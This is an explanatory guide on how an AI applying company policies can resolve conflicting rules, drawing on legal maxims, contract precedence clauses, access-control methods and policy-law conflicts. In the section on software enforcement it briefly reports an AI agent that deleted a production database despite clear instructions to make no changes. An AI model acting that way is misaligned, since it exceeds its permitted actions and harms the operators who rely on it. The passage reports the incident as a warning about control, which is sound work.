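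The specific rule creates an exception and leaves the general rule in force for everything else. Suppose staff may not claim for taxis, but night-shift staff may claim for a taxi home after 11 p.m. The general ban still applies to a night-shift worker who leaves at 9 p.m. The general rule also helps to interpret the exception. If the ban exists to save money, the exception probably doesn't cover a limousine.

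A more specific rule doesn't always conflict with the general one. *The Lex Specialis Principle and its Uses in Legal Argumentation* (Zorzetto, 2012) gives an example from Slovenia, where everyone may use their own language before public authorities, and a narrower rule lets parties use theirs in court hearings. The narrower rule only spells out the general right. Lawyers also use the lex specialis maxim to stop two compatible rules from applying at once. If staff get $40 a day for meals when traveling and $60 a day at conferences, the maxim supports paying $60 for a conference day instead of the combined $100.

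Sometimes the general rule should prevail. The Commission mentions cases where the specific rule would frustrate the general rule's purpose, harm third parties who benefit from it, or upset the balance of rights and duties it sets. Suppose a company forbids anyone to work alone on live electrical equipment, but a maintenance team's own rule lets senior electricians do so at night. The team's rule is more specific, but it removes the protection at night, when help is hardest to find. An AI shouldn't treat it as an exception without a ruling from whoever is responsible for safety.

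### Telling which rule is more specific

One rule is more specific than another if every case it covers also falls under the other, but not the reverse. Document length doesn't matter, so a two-line memo about trade fairs can be more specific than a 30-page travel policy.

GAO, the audit agency of the U.S. Congress, applied this idea to two provisions on how long federal money remained available. One covered programs under about twenty acts, and the other covered only a job-training act. GAO treated the job-training provision as an exception to the broader one, so the training money remained available until September 1980, a year longer than money for the other programs.

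Other pairs are harder to compare because, as Zorzetto notes, a rule may be special in its subject, the conduct it regulates, or its time or place. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Radzanower v. Touche Ross & Co* (1976), an investor sued a Boston bank in New York under a 1934 securities law that allowed suits wherever the defendant did business. But a banking law from the 1860s allowed suits against a national bank only in the district where it was established.

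Eight of the nine justices treated the banking law as the specific one, because Congress had written it with the particular problems of banks in mind. Justice John Paul Stevens disagreed, arguing that one law was specific to a kind of defendant and the other to a kind of lawsuit. Most suits against banks had nothing to do with securities law, and most securities suits didn't involve national banks, so "with equal logic" either law could be an exception to the other. Stevens also doubted that Congress had given the banking provision more thought, since it was a minor part of a much larger act.

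Stevens was right about the logic. This is an intersection in Ross's terms, and the test of inclusion can't settle it. The same problem arises in company policies. If interns may not work after 6 p.m., and warehouse staff must stay until the monthly stock count is finished, neither rule is more specific for an intern who works in the warehouse.

Lawyers often solve such cases by treating one rule as an exception because of its function. Carpentier cites a law that punishes killing and another that exempts offenders with a psychological disorder. The two only partly overlap, but lawyers read the exemption as a limit on every offense, including killing. A hiring freeze makes sense only as a limit on managers' ordinary power to hire, so it should prevail over a rule that lets them replace staff who leave. The limit on interns' hours is probably also meant to restrict what any team can ask of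 them. An AI can use this argument, but it should say that it is inferring the rule's function, because the wording alone doesn't make either rule more specific.

### Later over earlier

The main reason a later rule overrides an earlier one is that rule-makers must be able to change their rules. Dzierżon adds that whoever issues a later decree is assumed to know about the earlier one. The maxim is strongest between rules of equal rank from the same source. The International Law Commission applies it most readily to treaties that share institutions or aims. Between treaties from different fields, the later date doesn't necessarily create any presumption. So if finance changes its own mileage rate, the new rate replaces the old. If a new HR rule clashes with an older IT rule, the dates are much weaker evidence of which one the company prefers.

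The AI should compare when the organization adopted each rule, because a reissued text can look newer than it is. Guarinoni mentions the awkward case of a law republished to correct misprints.

In *Radzanower*, the U.S. Supreme Court recognized two kinds of implied repeal, in which the new rule doesn't mention the old one:

- The two rules are irreconcilable. The later one then repeals the earlier one, but only to the extent of the conflict.
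- The later rule covers the whole subject of the earlier one, and its makers clearly intended it as a substitute.

Suppose a 2022 memo lets parents return from leave part-time. If a new policy changes only the notice period for leave, the memo still applies. But if the new policy is a complete set of rules on parental leave and doesn't cover part-time returns, it may have replaced the memo without contradicting it.

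Courts are reluctant to find that a later law repealed an earlier one by implication. The majority in *Radzanower* required a clear intention to repeal, and did not think it enough that two laws gave different results on the same facts. Under Canon 21 of the Catholic Church's 1983 *Code of Canon Law*, readers in doubt should similarly harmonize the two laws instead of assuming that the later one revoked the earlier.

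An implied repeal may also be reversible. Carpentier points out that if the legislature repeals the later law, the earlier one can apply again without a new decision. Canceling an explicit repeal, however, generally does not restore the old law. Suppose a company bans overseas travel for a year without mentioning an older rule that allows annual visits to suppliers. When the ban ends, the visits can resume. An AI should therefore not record an end date for the older rule merely because a later one displaced it.

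### When the maxims clash

Two maxims can support opposite answers. The table shows the three possible clashes between them.

| Clash | Usual answer | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier higher rule against later lower rule | The higher rule | Little |
| Earlier specific rule against later general rule | The specific rule | The International Law Commission leaves it to context |
| Higher general rule against lower specific rule | The higher rule, according to Guarinoni | Bobbio found no settled answer |

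The second clash is the most common in the sources. In *Mancari*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that without a clear intention to the contrary, a general statute does not nullify a specific one, "regardless of the priority of enactment", and it followed this principle two years later in *Radzanower*. Church law is similar. When decrees on individual cases conflict, canon 53 of the Vatican's code gives priority to the particular decree over the general one. The later decree prevails only if both are equally particular or equally general. Canon 20 likewise protects special laws from later universal ones unless the later law expressly provides otherwise.

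Cardoso reports that Bobbio also favored the specific rule in lectures from the 1950s. But Guarinoni cites Bobbio among writers who think either maxim can prevail, and argues that they have confused two steps. An interpreter first has to decide whether the older rule is an exception, and then which rule to prefer. On this view, when the later rule appears to prevail, the interpreter has already decided that the older rule was not an exception. The more specific rule therefore always prevails over the later one, but deciding what counts as specific can take a lot of judgment.

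The Commission, by contrast, thinks no general formula can rank the two maxims, so the interpreter has to look at the context. For a company, preferring the specific rule is a sensible starting point, as long as the AI abandons that preference when the evidence suggests that the new policy was meant to remove old exceptions.

The third clash, between a narrower rule and a higher one, should be easier to resolve inside a company. If the narrower rule could override the higher one, any department could exempt itself from a company policy by writing a rule about its own staff. The higher rule should therefore prevail unless the higher authority allowed the exception. Some organizations explicitly rank their documents, and that ranking replaces the maxims wherever it applies.

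The maxims don't help when conflicting rules have the same date, rank and generality. Bobbio saw three options: drop one rule, drop both, or keep both by interpreting them in a way that removes the conflict. For example, if a handbook requires staff to copy their manager on every client email on one page and forbids it on another, dropping both rules would leave the choice to staff. Bobbio rejected a general preference for permissive rules because a permission for one person is often a burden on another. The choice depends on whose interest should prevail, which can't be determined from the form of the rules, so an AI should send this kind of conflict to the policy owner.

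### Is the later-rule maxim a matter of logic?

If logic required the later rule to win, an AI could apply the maxim without asking whether the organization had adopted it. Kelsen came close to this view in 1914, arguing that two contradictory rules could not both be valid in a unified system and that the later one had to prevail.

*Is Lex Posterior Necessary in Legal Systems?* describes two objections to treating the maxim as a principle of logic. Even if one of the rules has to give way, logic doesn't determine which, so a system could keep the earlier one. And a logical principle shouldn't have exceptions, yet this maxim often loses to the other two. Kelsen seems to have abandoned the claim about the later rule in the 1920s. According to Carpentier, Kelsen still thought in 1960 that a conflict of norms was as meaningless as a logical contradiction, but two years later he accepted that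 both norms could be valid. On this late view, a legal system may adopt the maxim as a rule or leave it out.

A company can easily issue two valid instructions that nobody can follow together. Munzer's *Validity and Legal Conflicts* also questions the doctrine that valid legal rules cannot conflict, and traces some defenses of it to the belief that such a conflict would be a logical contradiction. But rules, unlike statements of fact, aren't true or false, so a conflict between them isn't a logical contradiction.

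The Argentine legal philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin argued that the later-rule maxim is necessary in a different sense. They held that having authority means being able to change what people must or may do. Without the maxim, a new decision could never change an old one, so there would be no authority at all. The reply is that an authority could change its rules by explicit repeal alone, withdrawing the old rule by name before a contrary one could take effect.

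The reply is convincing, because some legal systems let the earlier rule win. Under canon 67 of the Catholic Church's code of canon law, if two written favors conflict and are equally specific, the earlier one normally prevails unless the later one mentions it. British judges likewise do not treat an ordinary statute as impliedly repealing an earlier one of constitutional importance.

A company is therefore free to decide that its policies end only when their owners withdraw them by name. *Is Lex Posterior Necessary in Legal Systems?* mentions another possible arrangement, in which a court that finds a conflict must ask the legislature to confirm the repeal. Getting that confirmation would be slow in a country, but in a company it may take one email to the policy owner.

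### Do the maxims only justify a choice already made?

In 1950, the American law professor Karl Llewellyn argued that the canons of interpretation, which include these maxims, come in opposing pairs. He listed 28 pairs, each with a "thrust" and a "parry", to show that a judge could find a respectable canon for either result.

*Radzanower* supports the objection. Stevens showed that the preference for the specific law could help either side, and that the later-rule maxim favored the investor. Even harmonization did not settle the case, because the majority thought the laws could coexist if investors sued banks in the banks' home districts, while Stevens thought the banking law could be read as merely permitting suits there. Guarinoni observes that lawyers often use the maxims to justify a result they prefer for other reasons, while presenting that result as automatic.

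Justice Scalia later replied to Llewellyn that a canon is only one indication of meaning, and can give way to stronger indications without being worthless. Many canons that seem to conflict are also compatible once you state when each applies. For example, canon 53 reconciles "the later rule prevails" with "an earlier specific rule survives" by using the date only when the decrees are equally specific. Guarinoni thinks analyzing the steps at least allows a more rational choice.

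These replies reduce the problem but don't remove it. A language model can write a fluent justification for almost any answer, so its use of a maxim is weak evidence that the answer is right. A useful check is to have the AI make the best case for the rule it plans to reject before it answers. If the cases for the two rules are about equally strong, the AI should report the conflict as unresolved.

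### What carries over to a company

The legal maxims assume a fairly careful lawmaker, which a company with many departments rarely has. But Guarinoni calls the single, consistent legislator a myth even in actual legislatures, because assemblies often pass a law without noticing that it contradicts an older rule. The maxims can still be useful in a company, though some carry over better than others.

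The maxim that a higher rule overrides a lower one needs the least adjustment, because it depends on delegated power rather than on anyone's care or memory. The maxim that a specific rule overrides a general one also works fairly well. For example, the person who wrote a rule on hotel prices at trade fairs probably knew more about them than whoever wrote the general cap. The maxim that a later rule overrides an earlier one is weaker when the documents come from different departments, since whoever wrote the new rule may never have seen the old one.

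The presumption against implied repeal is the most doubtful. It protects old laws partly because a legislature that wants to change a well-known rule usually says so. In a company, an old addendum may survive only because nobody remembered to withdraw it. Stevens distinguished these situations in *Radzanower*. The hiring preference in *Mancari* was clear, important and in active use: Native Americans' share of jobs at the Bureau rose from 34% in 1934 to 57% in 1972. But where old rules were unimportant and unclear, Stevens expected a new law to repeal some of this "ancient underbrush".

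An AI can look for evidence of which kind of rule it has found:

- Have employees used the old rule recently, and has the company accepted it?
- Does the reason for it still exist?
- Did the author of the new policy know about it?
- Does anyone still take responsibility for it?

If the answers are mostly yes, the AI has good grounds for keeping the old rule as an exception. If they are mostly no, the presumption is weak, but neglect alone doesn't repeal a rule. The AI should then ask the policy owner to confirm or withdraw the old rule, especially if an employee has already spent money relying on it.

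### The hotel claim

Document B is a later, general rule that caps rooms at $220, and document C is an earlier, specific rule that allows up to $320 for trade fairs. The salesperson could have obeyed both by booking a room for $220, but that would have made C's permission useless, so harmonization doesn't resolve the conflict.

If the finance director never approved C, the group policies take priority under document F, and the maxim that a higher rule overrides a lower one gives the same result. In that case, the provisional answer is still $500.

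If the approval is found, F no longer gives the group policies priority. C is more specific than B, and B doesn't mention C, so nothing shows a clear intention to repeal C. C would therefore survive as an exception to B and, by the same reasoning, to version 3 (document A), which governs this booking. The company would then pay the full $580.

C's age is the main weakness in that argument. An approval from 2024 would be older than both versions of the policy, and the finance director may have forgotten about C when approving B. The AI should check whether the approval extends to later versions and whether the company has recently paid claims under C. It should include what it finds when it asks the finance director about the missing approval.

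## Declaring an order of precedence between documents

An organization can settle many conflicts in advance by declaring an order of precedence, a ranking of its documents that determines which one prevails. An AI should apply such a ranking before the default maxims. Contract lawyers are familiar with these rankings because a large contract may consist of a signed agreement, general conditions, drawings and attachments by different authors.

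### The US federal clause

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) is the rulebook for purchases by US federal agencies. Its clause 52.215-8, FAR's *Order of Precedence-Uniform Contract Format* (1997), ranks the parts of a contract in this order:

1. The Schedule, which covers matters such as prices, quantities and delivery dates (but not the specifications)
2. Representations and other instructions
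3. Contract clauses
4. Other documents, exhibits and attachments
5. The specifications, which describe what the contractor must supply

Suppose the Schedule sets delivery for 1 June and an attachment sets it for 15 June. The contractor has to deliver by 1 June.

The 1997 wording was still in the codified regulation in March 2026, but the government is rewriting the whole FAR and agencies already use replacement texts. Courtney (2025), in *FAR Class Deviation (Number 26-08) for FAR Part 15*, told buyers at the Department of Homeland Security to use a new version of the clause from 3 November 2025. The new version keeps the five ranks but replaces "solicitation" with "request for proposal". The Defense Department switched to the revised Part 15, which prescribes the clause, on 16 March 2026, according to its *Class Deviation* (2026). The law firm Wiley reports in *FAR Council Issues Second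 Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026) that a formal proposal covering Part 15 and its clauses followed on 18 September, with no date for a final rule. An AI that cites the clause should therefore give its date as well as its number.

### Relying on the ranking: *Hensel Phelps*

Federal construction contracts use another clause, FAR's *Specifications and Drawings for Construction* (1997), under which the specifications prevail over the drawings. If an item appears in only one of them, the contractor must still supply it, because its absence from the other doesn't create a conflict.

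Cohen Seglias' *Order of Precedence*, a law firm's guide, describes how a court applied an order-of-precedence clause in *Hensel Phelps Construction Co. v. United States* (1989). In a contract for a building at Tinker Air Force Base, the specifications required at least 18 inches of fill under the concrete floors, but a note on the drawings required 36. The excavation subcontractor relied on the clause, which ranked the specifications above the drawings, and priced 18 inches. Hensel Phelps used that price in its own bid. The government's contracting officer later ordered 36 inches, so Hensel Phelps claimed the cost of the extra work.

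A board of contract appeals rejected the claim, reasoning that the discrepancy was obvious and the contractor should have asked about it. A federal appeals court reversed the decision because the clause had already resolved the conflict. The contractor therefore had no duty to ask, even if it had noticed the discrepancy before bidding. To deter contractors from trying to profit from such mistakes, the court also required them to show that they relied on the ranking when they set their price.

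An AI working for an organization has less reason than a bidder to keep quiet about a conflict between documents. The government had to pay extra for a requirement in its own drawings, a cost it could have avoided by correcting the documents before bidding. An AI should apply the ranking and report the conflict to the policy owners.

The ranking resolved this conflict because the two figures were in different classes of document. If one drawing had required 18 inches and another 36, the contractor would have had to refer the discrepancy to the contracting officer, or go ahead at its own risk and expense. Similarly, a company's ranking that puts group policies above team guides can't resolve a contradiction between two group policies.

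Some agencies also rank documents within a single class. *Specifications and Drawings for Construction* (2019), in the General Services Administration's purchasing manual (GSAM), gives large-scale drawings precedence over small-scale ones. The Department of Veterans Affairs' clause, which FindLaw reproduces, generally gives precedence to the more detailed drawing. It also requires contractors to compare all the documents and promptly report any discrepancy.

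### Harmonizing first: *RWE v. Bentley*

In *RWE Npower Renewables v. JN Bentley* (2014), England's Court of Appeal held that a contract's ranking of its documents applies only after attempts to reconcile them have failed. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, Bentley was doing civil engineering work for a hydroelectric scheme in Scotland. Two of the contract's eight documents defined when one section of the work was complete, and Bentley would owe damages if it missed the completion date. The higher-ranked document required the intake, pipeline, tailrace and powerhouse to be complete "to allow Hydro Plant to be installed". The lower-ranked one gave a similar definition, then listed all the works that Bentley had to finish.

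Bentley argued that the definitions were irreconcilable, so only the higher-ranked one applied. Under that definition, it said, it had to build only enough for the plant to be installed. An adjudicator agreed, but the High Court and the Court of Appeal did not. The Court of Appeal held that readers should treat contract documents as complementary as far as possible, and use the ranking only for a "clear and irreconcilable discrepancy". Even then, the ranking displaces only the conflicting part of the lower document.

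*Hensel Phelps* might have been decided differently under this approach. The specifications set only a minimum, so laying 36 inches of fill would have satisfied both documents. But the usual American construction clause covers any "difference" between specifications and drawings, even when it is possible to follow both. An organization should therefore define when its ranking applies as carefully as it chooses the ranking itself.

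The English approach is the better default for company policies because lower documents are often written to add detail to higher ones, as when the IT procedure defines "promptly" as within 24 hours. Treating such a difference as a conflict would discard useful information.

### The case against fixed rankings

In *Interpretations and Clarifications Part 3*, O'Beirne (2025) argues that order-of-precedence clauses often do more harm than good. O'Beirne, an engineer who manages specifications for a design firm, finds several problems in nine examples from real construction contracts.

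The most serious problem with a fixed order of precedence is that it may give the wrong answer. Suppose drawings require stainless steel bolts for a corrosive environment, and the specifications require carbon steel. If the drawings are right but the specifications rank higher, the contractor has to install bolts that will rust. Nobody can choose the right ranking in advance without knowing which document will contain the mistake.

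Some clauses also contradict themselves. One example first makes the specifications prevail over the drawings, then requires the contractor to send any discrepancy between them to the engineer. Other clauses use terms such as "special notes" without making clear which documents they mean. A ranking can also serve as a second, conflicting list of what the contract includes. One example leaves out change orders but includes the contractor's shop drawings, which the standard forms don't treat as contract documents.

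The leading standard construction contracts in the United States, published by the American Institute of Architects (AIA) and the Engineers Joint Contract Documents Committee, have no general ranking of documents. They treat all the documents as complementary and have the architect or engineer resolve conflicts. The AIA explains in its guidance that "no one document constitutes the best authority on all issues". For owners who insist on a ranking, it offers a model that puts the drawings and the technical specifications on the same level and leaves conflicts between them to the architect.

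O'Beirne accepts that rankings have advantages. Bidders know which requirement to price, and they send fewer questions to the designers.

The case for a ranking is stronger inside an organization. A building project has an architect to answer questions, while an AI may handle thousands of routine requests. Without a ranking, more conflicts must wait for a person or depend on how the AI applies the maxims. A company can also correct its own documents without negotiating with a contractor. But the problem of the steel bolts remains, so an AI should ask before acting if the ranking produces a result that seems dangerous or defeats the higher rule's purpose.

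### A rule on policies

A company can declare its order of precedence in a rule on policies, a document that governs how it makes and ranks all the others. A typical ranking might look like this:

| Level | Document | Who adopts it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Charter or bylaws | Owners or members |
| 2 | Board resolutions | Board |
| 3 | Group policies | Executives to whom the board has delegated power |
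| 4 | Department or country policies | Head of the department or country |
| 5 | Team guides and procedures | Team manager |

The company should record each document's level in its register of binding documents. This avoids a separate list that may conflict with the register, and it lets software compare the levels of two passages.

A lower document should sometimes prevail. Standard American subcontracts generally take priority over the main contract because the main contractor may have deliberately agreed to different terms. O'Beirne gives the example of a small firm that paints lines in parking lots and can't supply the insurance the main contract requires. The main contractor can hire the firm anyway and carry the risk itself.

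Whoever is responsible for the risk, normally the owner of the higher rule, should decide whether to approve an exception to a company policy. A head of sales shouldn't be able to exempt the sales team from a data-security policy, because the security officer would have to deal with any breach. The approval should be in writing and state which rule it modifies, whom it covers, when it ends and whether it survives a new version of the rule.

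### Ranking by subject

Ranking documents by level doesn't resolve a conflict between two documents of the same rank. For example, two group policies conflict if the travel policy requires staff to upload receipts every evening over the hotel's Wi-Fi and the security policy bans public Wi-Fi for company work.

The company can resolve this by deciding which policy prevails on each subject. The security policy could prevail on how staff connect to company systems, and the travel policy on what they may spend. An AI should identify the subject of a conflict by finding the specific point on which the two rules differ. Here they differ on whether staff may use hotel Wi-Fi, so the security policy prevails, even though the problem arose on a business trip.

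Some conflicts fall under two subjects. A conflict over monitoring employees' laptops, for example, concerns both security and employment. The company can decide in advance which policy takes precedence in such cases, or name a person to decide them.

### How access-control systems combine rules

Programs that decide who may open a file face a similar problem when one policy permits a request and another denies it. XACML, a standard language for writing such policies, offers several ways to combine them. *Detecting Incompleteness, Conflicting and Unreachability XACML Policies using Answer Set Programming* (2015) describes four common ones. Suppose one policy permits members of a payroll project to open the salary file, another forbids contractors to open it, and a contractor on the project asks for access:

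| Method | How it works | Result for the contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Deny overrides | A denial outweighs any permission | Denied |
| Permit overrides | A permission outweighs any denial | Permitted |
| First applicable | The first policy in the list that covers the request decides | Permitted if the project policy comes first |
| Only one applicable | The system decides only if exactly one policy covers the request | No decision |

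*XACML 3.0 in Answer Set Programming* (2012) describes the "first applicable" method, in which the system evaluates rules in the order their author listed them. An author can create an exception by placing it before the general rule, but someone who later adds a rule in the wrong place may accidentally change the result. Company documents also rarely have a meaningful order. The "only one applicable" method is useful for an AI that can ask a person, because it shows the conflict instead of selecting one of the rules.

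The system may also be unable to evaluate a rule, for example because information is missing. *Formal Specification and Integration of Distributed Security Policies* (2016) describes how "deny overrides" handles this. A definite denial still decides the result, but if a rule that might deny the request can't be evaluated, the result is undetermined even when another rule permits the request. So if the system can't tell whether the person asking for the salary file is a contractor, it shouldn't treat the project policy's permission as final. Likewise, before an AI relies on a permission, it should check the facts that would trigger a prohibition.

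Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, propose a longer sequence for controlling AI agents. They work for SuperAgentX AI, a company in this field. Their system compares the policies that apply to a request in four steps:

1. Priority: the policy with the higher priority value prevails.
2. Effect: if the priorities are equal, a denial beats a requirement for human approval, which beats a permission.
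3. Specificity: if several policies remain, the most specific one prevails.
4. Version: this matters only if the first three steps leave a tie.

Because effect comes before specificity, a general ban overrides a specific permission of equal priority. For example, a ban on suppliers' gifts would override a permission to accept calendars, unless someone had given the permission a higher priority. The legal maxim that the specific rule prevails would usually give the opposite result. The last two steps can't restore the permission, because by then all the remaining policies have the same effect. For the same reason, a new permission can't override an old ban of equal priority, so the company has to withdraw outdated bans explicitly.

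The paper is also inconsistent about its own order. A later passage on resolving conflicts starts with effect and doesn't mention priority. Following that order would leave no way to make an exception to a ban.

The four-step order suits actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting records. It is less suitable for interpreting expense or leave policies, which contain many exceptions. Access-control methods mostly permit or deny requests, while company policies also set amounts, deadlines and duties.

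Whichever order a company chooses, it should have software apply the mechanical parts. In *From Alignment to Access Control*, Baracaldo (2026) warns that a rule written only in a language model's instructions is not guaranteed to be enforced, and gives the example of an AI agent that deleted a production database despite clear instructions not to make any changes. Software can reliably compare two documents' levels in a register, but a model or a person still has to judge whether the texts conflict.

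### "The stricter rule prevails"

A simpler rule is that the stricter of two requirements prevails. This works when both limit the same thing in the same direction. If two rules set different maximums for an amount, staff can obey both by staying within the lower one. If they set different minimums, staff can obey both by meeting the higher one. For example, if a site rule requires a helmet within 10 meters of a crane and a company rule requires one within 15 meters, wearing a helmet within 15 meters satisfies both.

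In other cases, neither rule is stricter:

- The rules may protect against different risks. A security rule requires staff to lock a storeroom door, while a fire-safety rule requires them to leave it unlocked.
- The rules may burden different people. A 30-day deadline for expense claims is stricter on employees than a 60-day one, but the longer deadline is harder on the finance team, which has to keep its accounts open.
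- The duties may be opposites. Deleting recruitment papers after six months is no stricter than keeping them for two years.

The principle also cancels exceptions. If a company bans overtime but permits it during the annual stock count, the ban is stricter, so the permission would never apply. "Deny overrides" has the same effect in access control.

Favoring the stricter document also has drawbacks. O'Beirne discusses a clause that requires the "better quality or greater quantity" whenever documents disagree. Bidders may add a hidden margin to their prices to protect themselves, and the owner pays it whether or not the documents conflict. Similarly, employees who expect a stricter rule to turn up somewhere may seek approvals that no policy requires.

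A company should therefore confine the principle to areas where the benefits of caution outweigh its drawbacks, such as safety and data security. It should also state whether lower-ranking documents may set stricter rules than higher-ranking ones. A team can reasonably add a safety check to a company procedure, but it shouldn't be able to cut a meal allowance that the company grants to everyone.

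### A model clause

1. This rule covers every document that the policy register lists as in force.
2. Read the documents together first. Use this ranking only if people cannot follow both rules, or if one rule forbids what the other permits. Apply it only to the part that conflicts.
3. A document at a higher level prevails over one at a lower level. The register gives each document's level.
4. Between documents at the same level, the policy responsible for the subject prevails. The register lists the responsible policy for each subject.
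5. Despite point 3, a lower document may set a stricter limit for safety or data security. It may not reduce a payment or benefit that a higher document grants.
6. Despite point 3, a lower document prevails if the owner of the higher document has approved the exception in writing. The approval must name the rule, the people it covers and an end date. It lapses when a new version of the rule takes effect, unless the owner renews it.
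7. If these points do not settle a conflict, refer it to the owners of both documents. If they disagree, the chief operating officer decides.
8. Anyone who uses this ranking must report the conflict to both owners, but may act without waiting for a reply.

Points 7 and 8 avoid the self-contradiction in O'Beirne's example, because people refer a conflict for a decision only when the ranking doesn't settle it. Point 6 requires policy owners to review exceptions whenever they issue a new version. This adds some work, but it keeps forgotten exceptions from staying in force for years.

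### The hotel claim

Document F sets a two-level order of precedence, with group policies above team documents. Because the sales addendum (document C) has no approval on file, the provisional answer is still $500. F doesn't rank version 3 of the expense policy against version 4, because both are group policies.

If F had said that the stricter rule prevails, the salesperson could not have claimed more than $250 a night even with the finance director's approval. F's actual wording allows approved exceptions but doesn't say how long they last. Under the model clause, an approval from 2024 would have lapsed when version 3 took effect in January 2025, unless the director had renewed it. Since F has no such provision, only the director can settle whether an old approval still applied in September 2026.

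## Handling a policy that conflicts with the law

An order of precedence ranks only an organization's own documents, and the laws that apply to the organization override all of them. Once an AI has worked out what the policies require, it therefore has to check whether that is legal. This is harder than comparing two policies, because the AI rarely has all the relevant laws and because whether a rule is legal can depend on facts that no document mentions.

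A policy and the law can differ in five main ways:

| Situation | Example | Can the company follow both? |
|---|---|---|
| The policy orders what the law forbids | A contract template contains an unlawful waiver | No |
| The policy forbids what the law requires or protects | A handbook bans all criticism of the company | No, if the company enforces the ban |
| The policy gives less than a legal minimum | A spending cap is lower than what an employee had to pay | No, if the cap is absolute |
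| The policy is stricter than the law | A company bans payments that the law allows | Usually |
| Two countries' laws conflict | One country penalizes a business relationship, and another forbids ending it for that reason | No policy can satisfy both laws |

### Policies that order an unlawful act

Between July 2020 and June 2024, about 148 employees who left the shoe retailer Foot Locker signed separation agreements to receive severance pay. The company's templates allowed them to report wrongdoing to government agencies but made them give up any award for doing so. US law offers such awards for reporting violations of securities law. Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) forbids anyone to "take any action to impede" a person from contacting SEC staff about a possible violation. The SEC's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026) found that the waiver broke this rule.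 Foot Locker agreed to pay $148,000 without admitting the findings.

Putting the waiver in the agreement was itself a violation, even though the SEC knew of no case in which Foot Locker had enforced it or an employee had kept quiet because of it. The sentence preserving the right to report didn't make the waiver lawful. An AI that fills in a template with such a waiver would therefore help commit a violation, even if nobody ever relied on the waiver.

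Foot Locker began removing the waiver in March 2024, before the SEC contacted it. But it used several templates and didn't update them all, so some agreements still contained the waiver until June. When a company finds an unlawful term in one document, an AI should search for the same term in all the others.

### Policies that forbid what the law protects

US labor law protects employees who discuss pay and working conditions with each other, whether or not they belong to a union. In its 2023 *Stericycle* decision, the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) set a test for workplace rules that might discourage this. According to SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, a rule such as a broad ban on negative comments about the company can be illegal if employees could reasonably read it as discouraging them from using their rights, even if it never mentions unions. Such a rule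 is still lawful if the employer proves a strong business reason for it and shows that narrower wording would not be enough.

According to the National Labor Relations Board's *Board Adopts New Standard for Assessing Lawfulness of Work Rules*, the Board replaced its previous test, which sorted rules into categories, with a case-by-case assessment. So an AI can't decide that a confidentiality rule is lawful merely because another company's similar rule was.

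The test may not last. On 26 August 2026, the Board's general counsel, Crystal Carey, wrote that she was asking the Board to overturn *Stericycle* in a case against Honeywell. Until the Board does so, its regional offices must keep applying the existing law. The Board's new majority overturned its first precedent in September, but Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts* reports that this precedent concerned discipline for employees' outbursts. As with policies, an AI needs to know which version of the law is in force, and it should treat a request to overturn a decision like a draft policy.

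### Policies that give less than a legal minimum

Section 2802 of the California Labor Code requires employers to reimburse all "necessary expenditures or losses" that employees incur as a direct consequence of doing their jobs. Section 2804 voids any agreement to give up this right. A company can still set a spending cap, but it must reimburse necessary costs above the cap.

In *Gattuso v. Harte-Hanks Shoppers* (2007), which concerned salespeople who drove their own cars for work, the California Supreme Court allowed employers to pay a fixed rate or a lump sum instead of calculating each person's actual costs. But if an employee shows that the payment didn't cover the costs they reasonably and necessarily incurred, the employer has to make up the difference. A hotel cap can work the same way, as an estimate that an employee may challenge.

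### Policies that are stricter than the law

The US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act bans bribes to foreign officials but makes an exception for payments that speed up routine government action, such as processing a visa. Many companies ban those payments too. Employees can obey both rules by never making such payments, so an AI should apply the company's ban and not treat the legal exception as permission.

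A stricter policy conflicts with the law if it takes away something the law guarantees. Suppose a warehouse, wanting to be especially careful about safety, asks every job applicant about past injuries. US disability law generally forbids such questions before a job offer, so the stricter policy is illegal.

### When two countries' laws conflict

The European Union's "blocking regulation" forbids EU companies to comply with certain US sanctions. In 2018, Telekom Deutschland ended its contracts with the German branch of Bank Melli Iran, which was under US sanctions. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that the prohibition applied even though no US authority had ordered the company to act. A company could generally end a contract without giving a reason, but if the evidence suggested that it was complying with the sanctions, it had to prove otherwise. The court also told German judges to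 weigh the economic harm the company might suffer if they annulled the termination.

A group policy of ending all contracts with parties on US sanctions lists could therefore be sensible in Texas and unlawful in Germany. An AI that applied it everywhere would miss the conflict, and preferring the stricter law wouldn't help because each law forbids what the other requires. The regulation lets companies ask the European Commission for permission to comply with the sanctions if refusing would seriously damage their interests. An AI shouldn't choose which law to break, but company lawyers can make that request.

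Some apparent conflicts may have a lawful solution. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a foreign court's order to hand over personal data is enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty. But a company may have another lawful ground for the transfer. If a US court orders a company to produce emails stored in Germany, an AI can preserve the emails and ask counsel before exporting anything.

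### What happens to the rest of the policy

An unlawful term doesn't usually invalidate the whole document. Under section 1599 of the California Civil Code, for example, a contract with both lawful and unlawful objects is void only as to the unlawful ones. Lawyers call this severance. Many contracts also include a severability clause so that courts will keep the remaining terms in force.

Courts sometimes refuse to strike out an agreement's unlawful terms and enforce the rest. In *Armendariz v. Foundation Health Psychcare Services* (2000), the California Supreme Court declined to enforce an agreement that required employees to take disputes to arbitration, limited the damages they could recover, and didn't require the employer to arbitrate its own claims. The court could not have made the agreement fair by striking out a single term.

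For most internal policies, an AI can leave out the unlawful term and follow the rest without deciding whether a court would sever it. If an interview guide contains two unlawful questions, the AI can skip them and use the others. If a cap is too low to cover one employee's necessary costs, it still applies to everyone whose necessary costs fall below it. But the AI should ask before removing a term that other terms depend on. In the Foot Locker agreements, the waiver was part of what employees accepted in exchange for severance pay. An AI that found the waiver unlawful shouldn't conclude that a former employee has to return the money.

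### Local addenda

Companies that operate in several places often attach a local addendum to a group policy, listing what changes in one country or state. Because the group policy normally ranks higher, it has to give the addendum priority on legal requirements. For example:

"If the law where an employee works requires the company to pay or provide more than this policy does, the company will meet that requirement. The local addendum lists the known differences and prevails over this policy on those points."

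The first sentence protects employees if the addendum is incomplete. The list is just as important, because a general promise to obey the law doesn't specify what an AI should pay.

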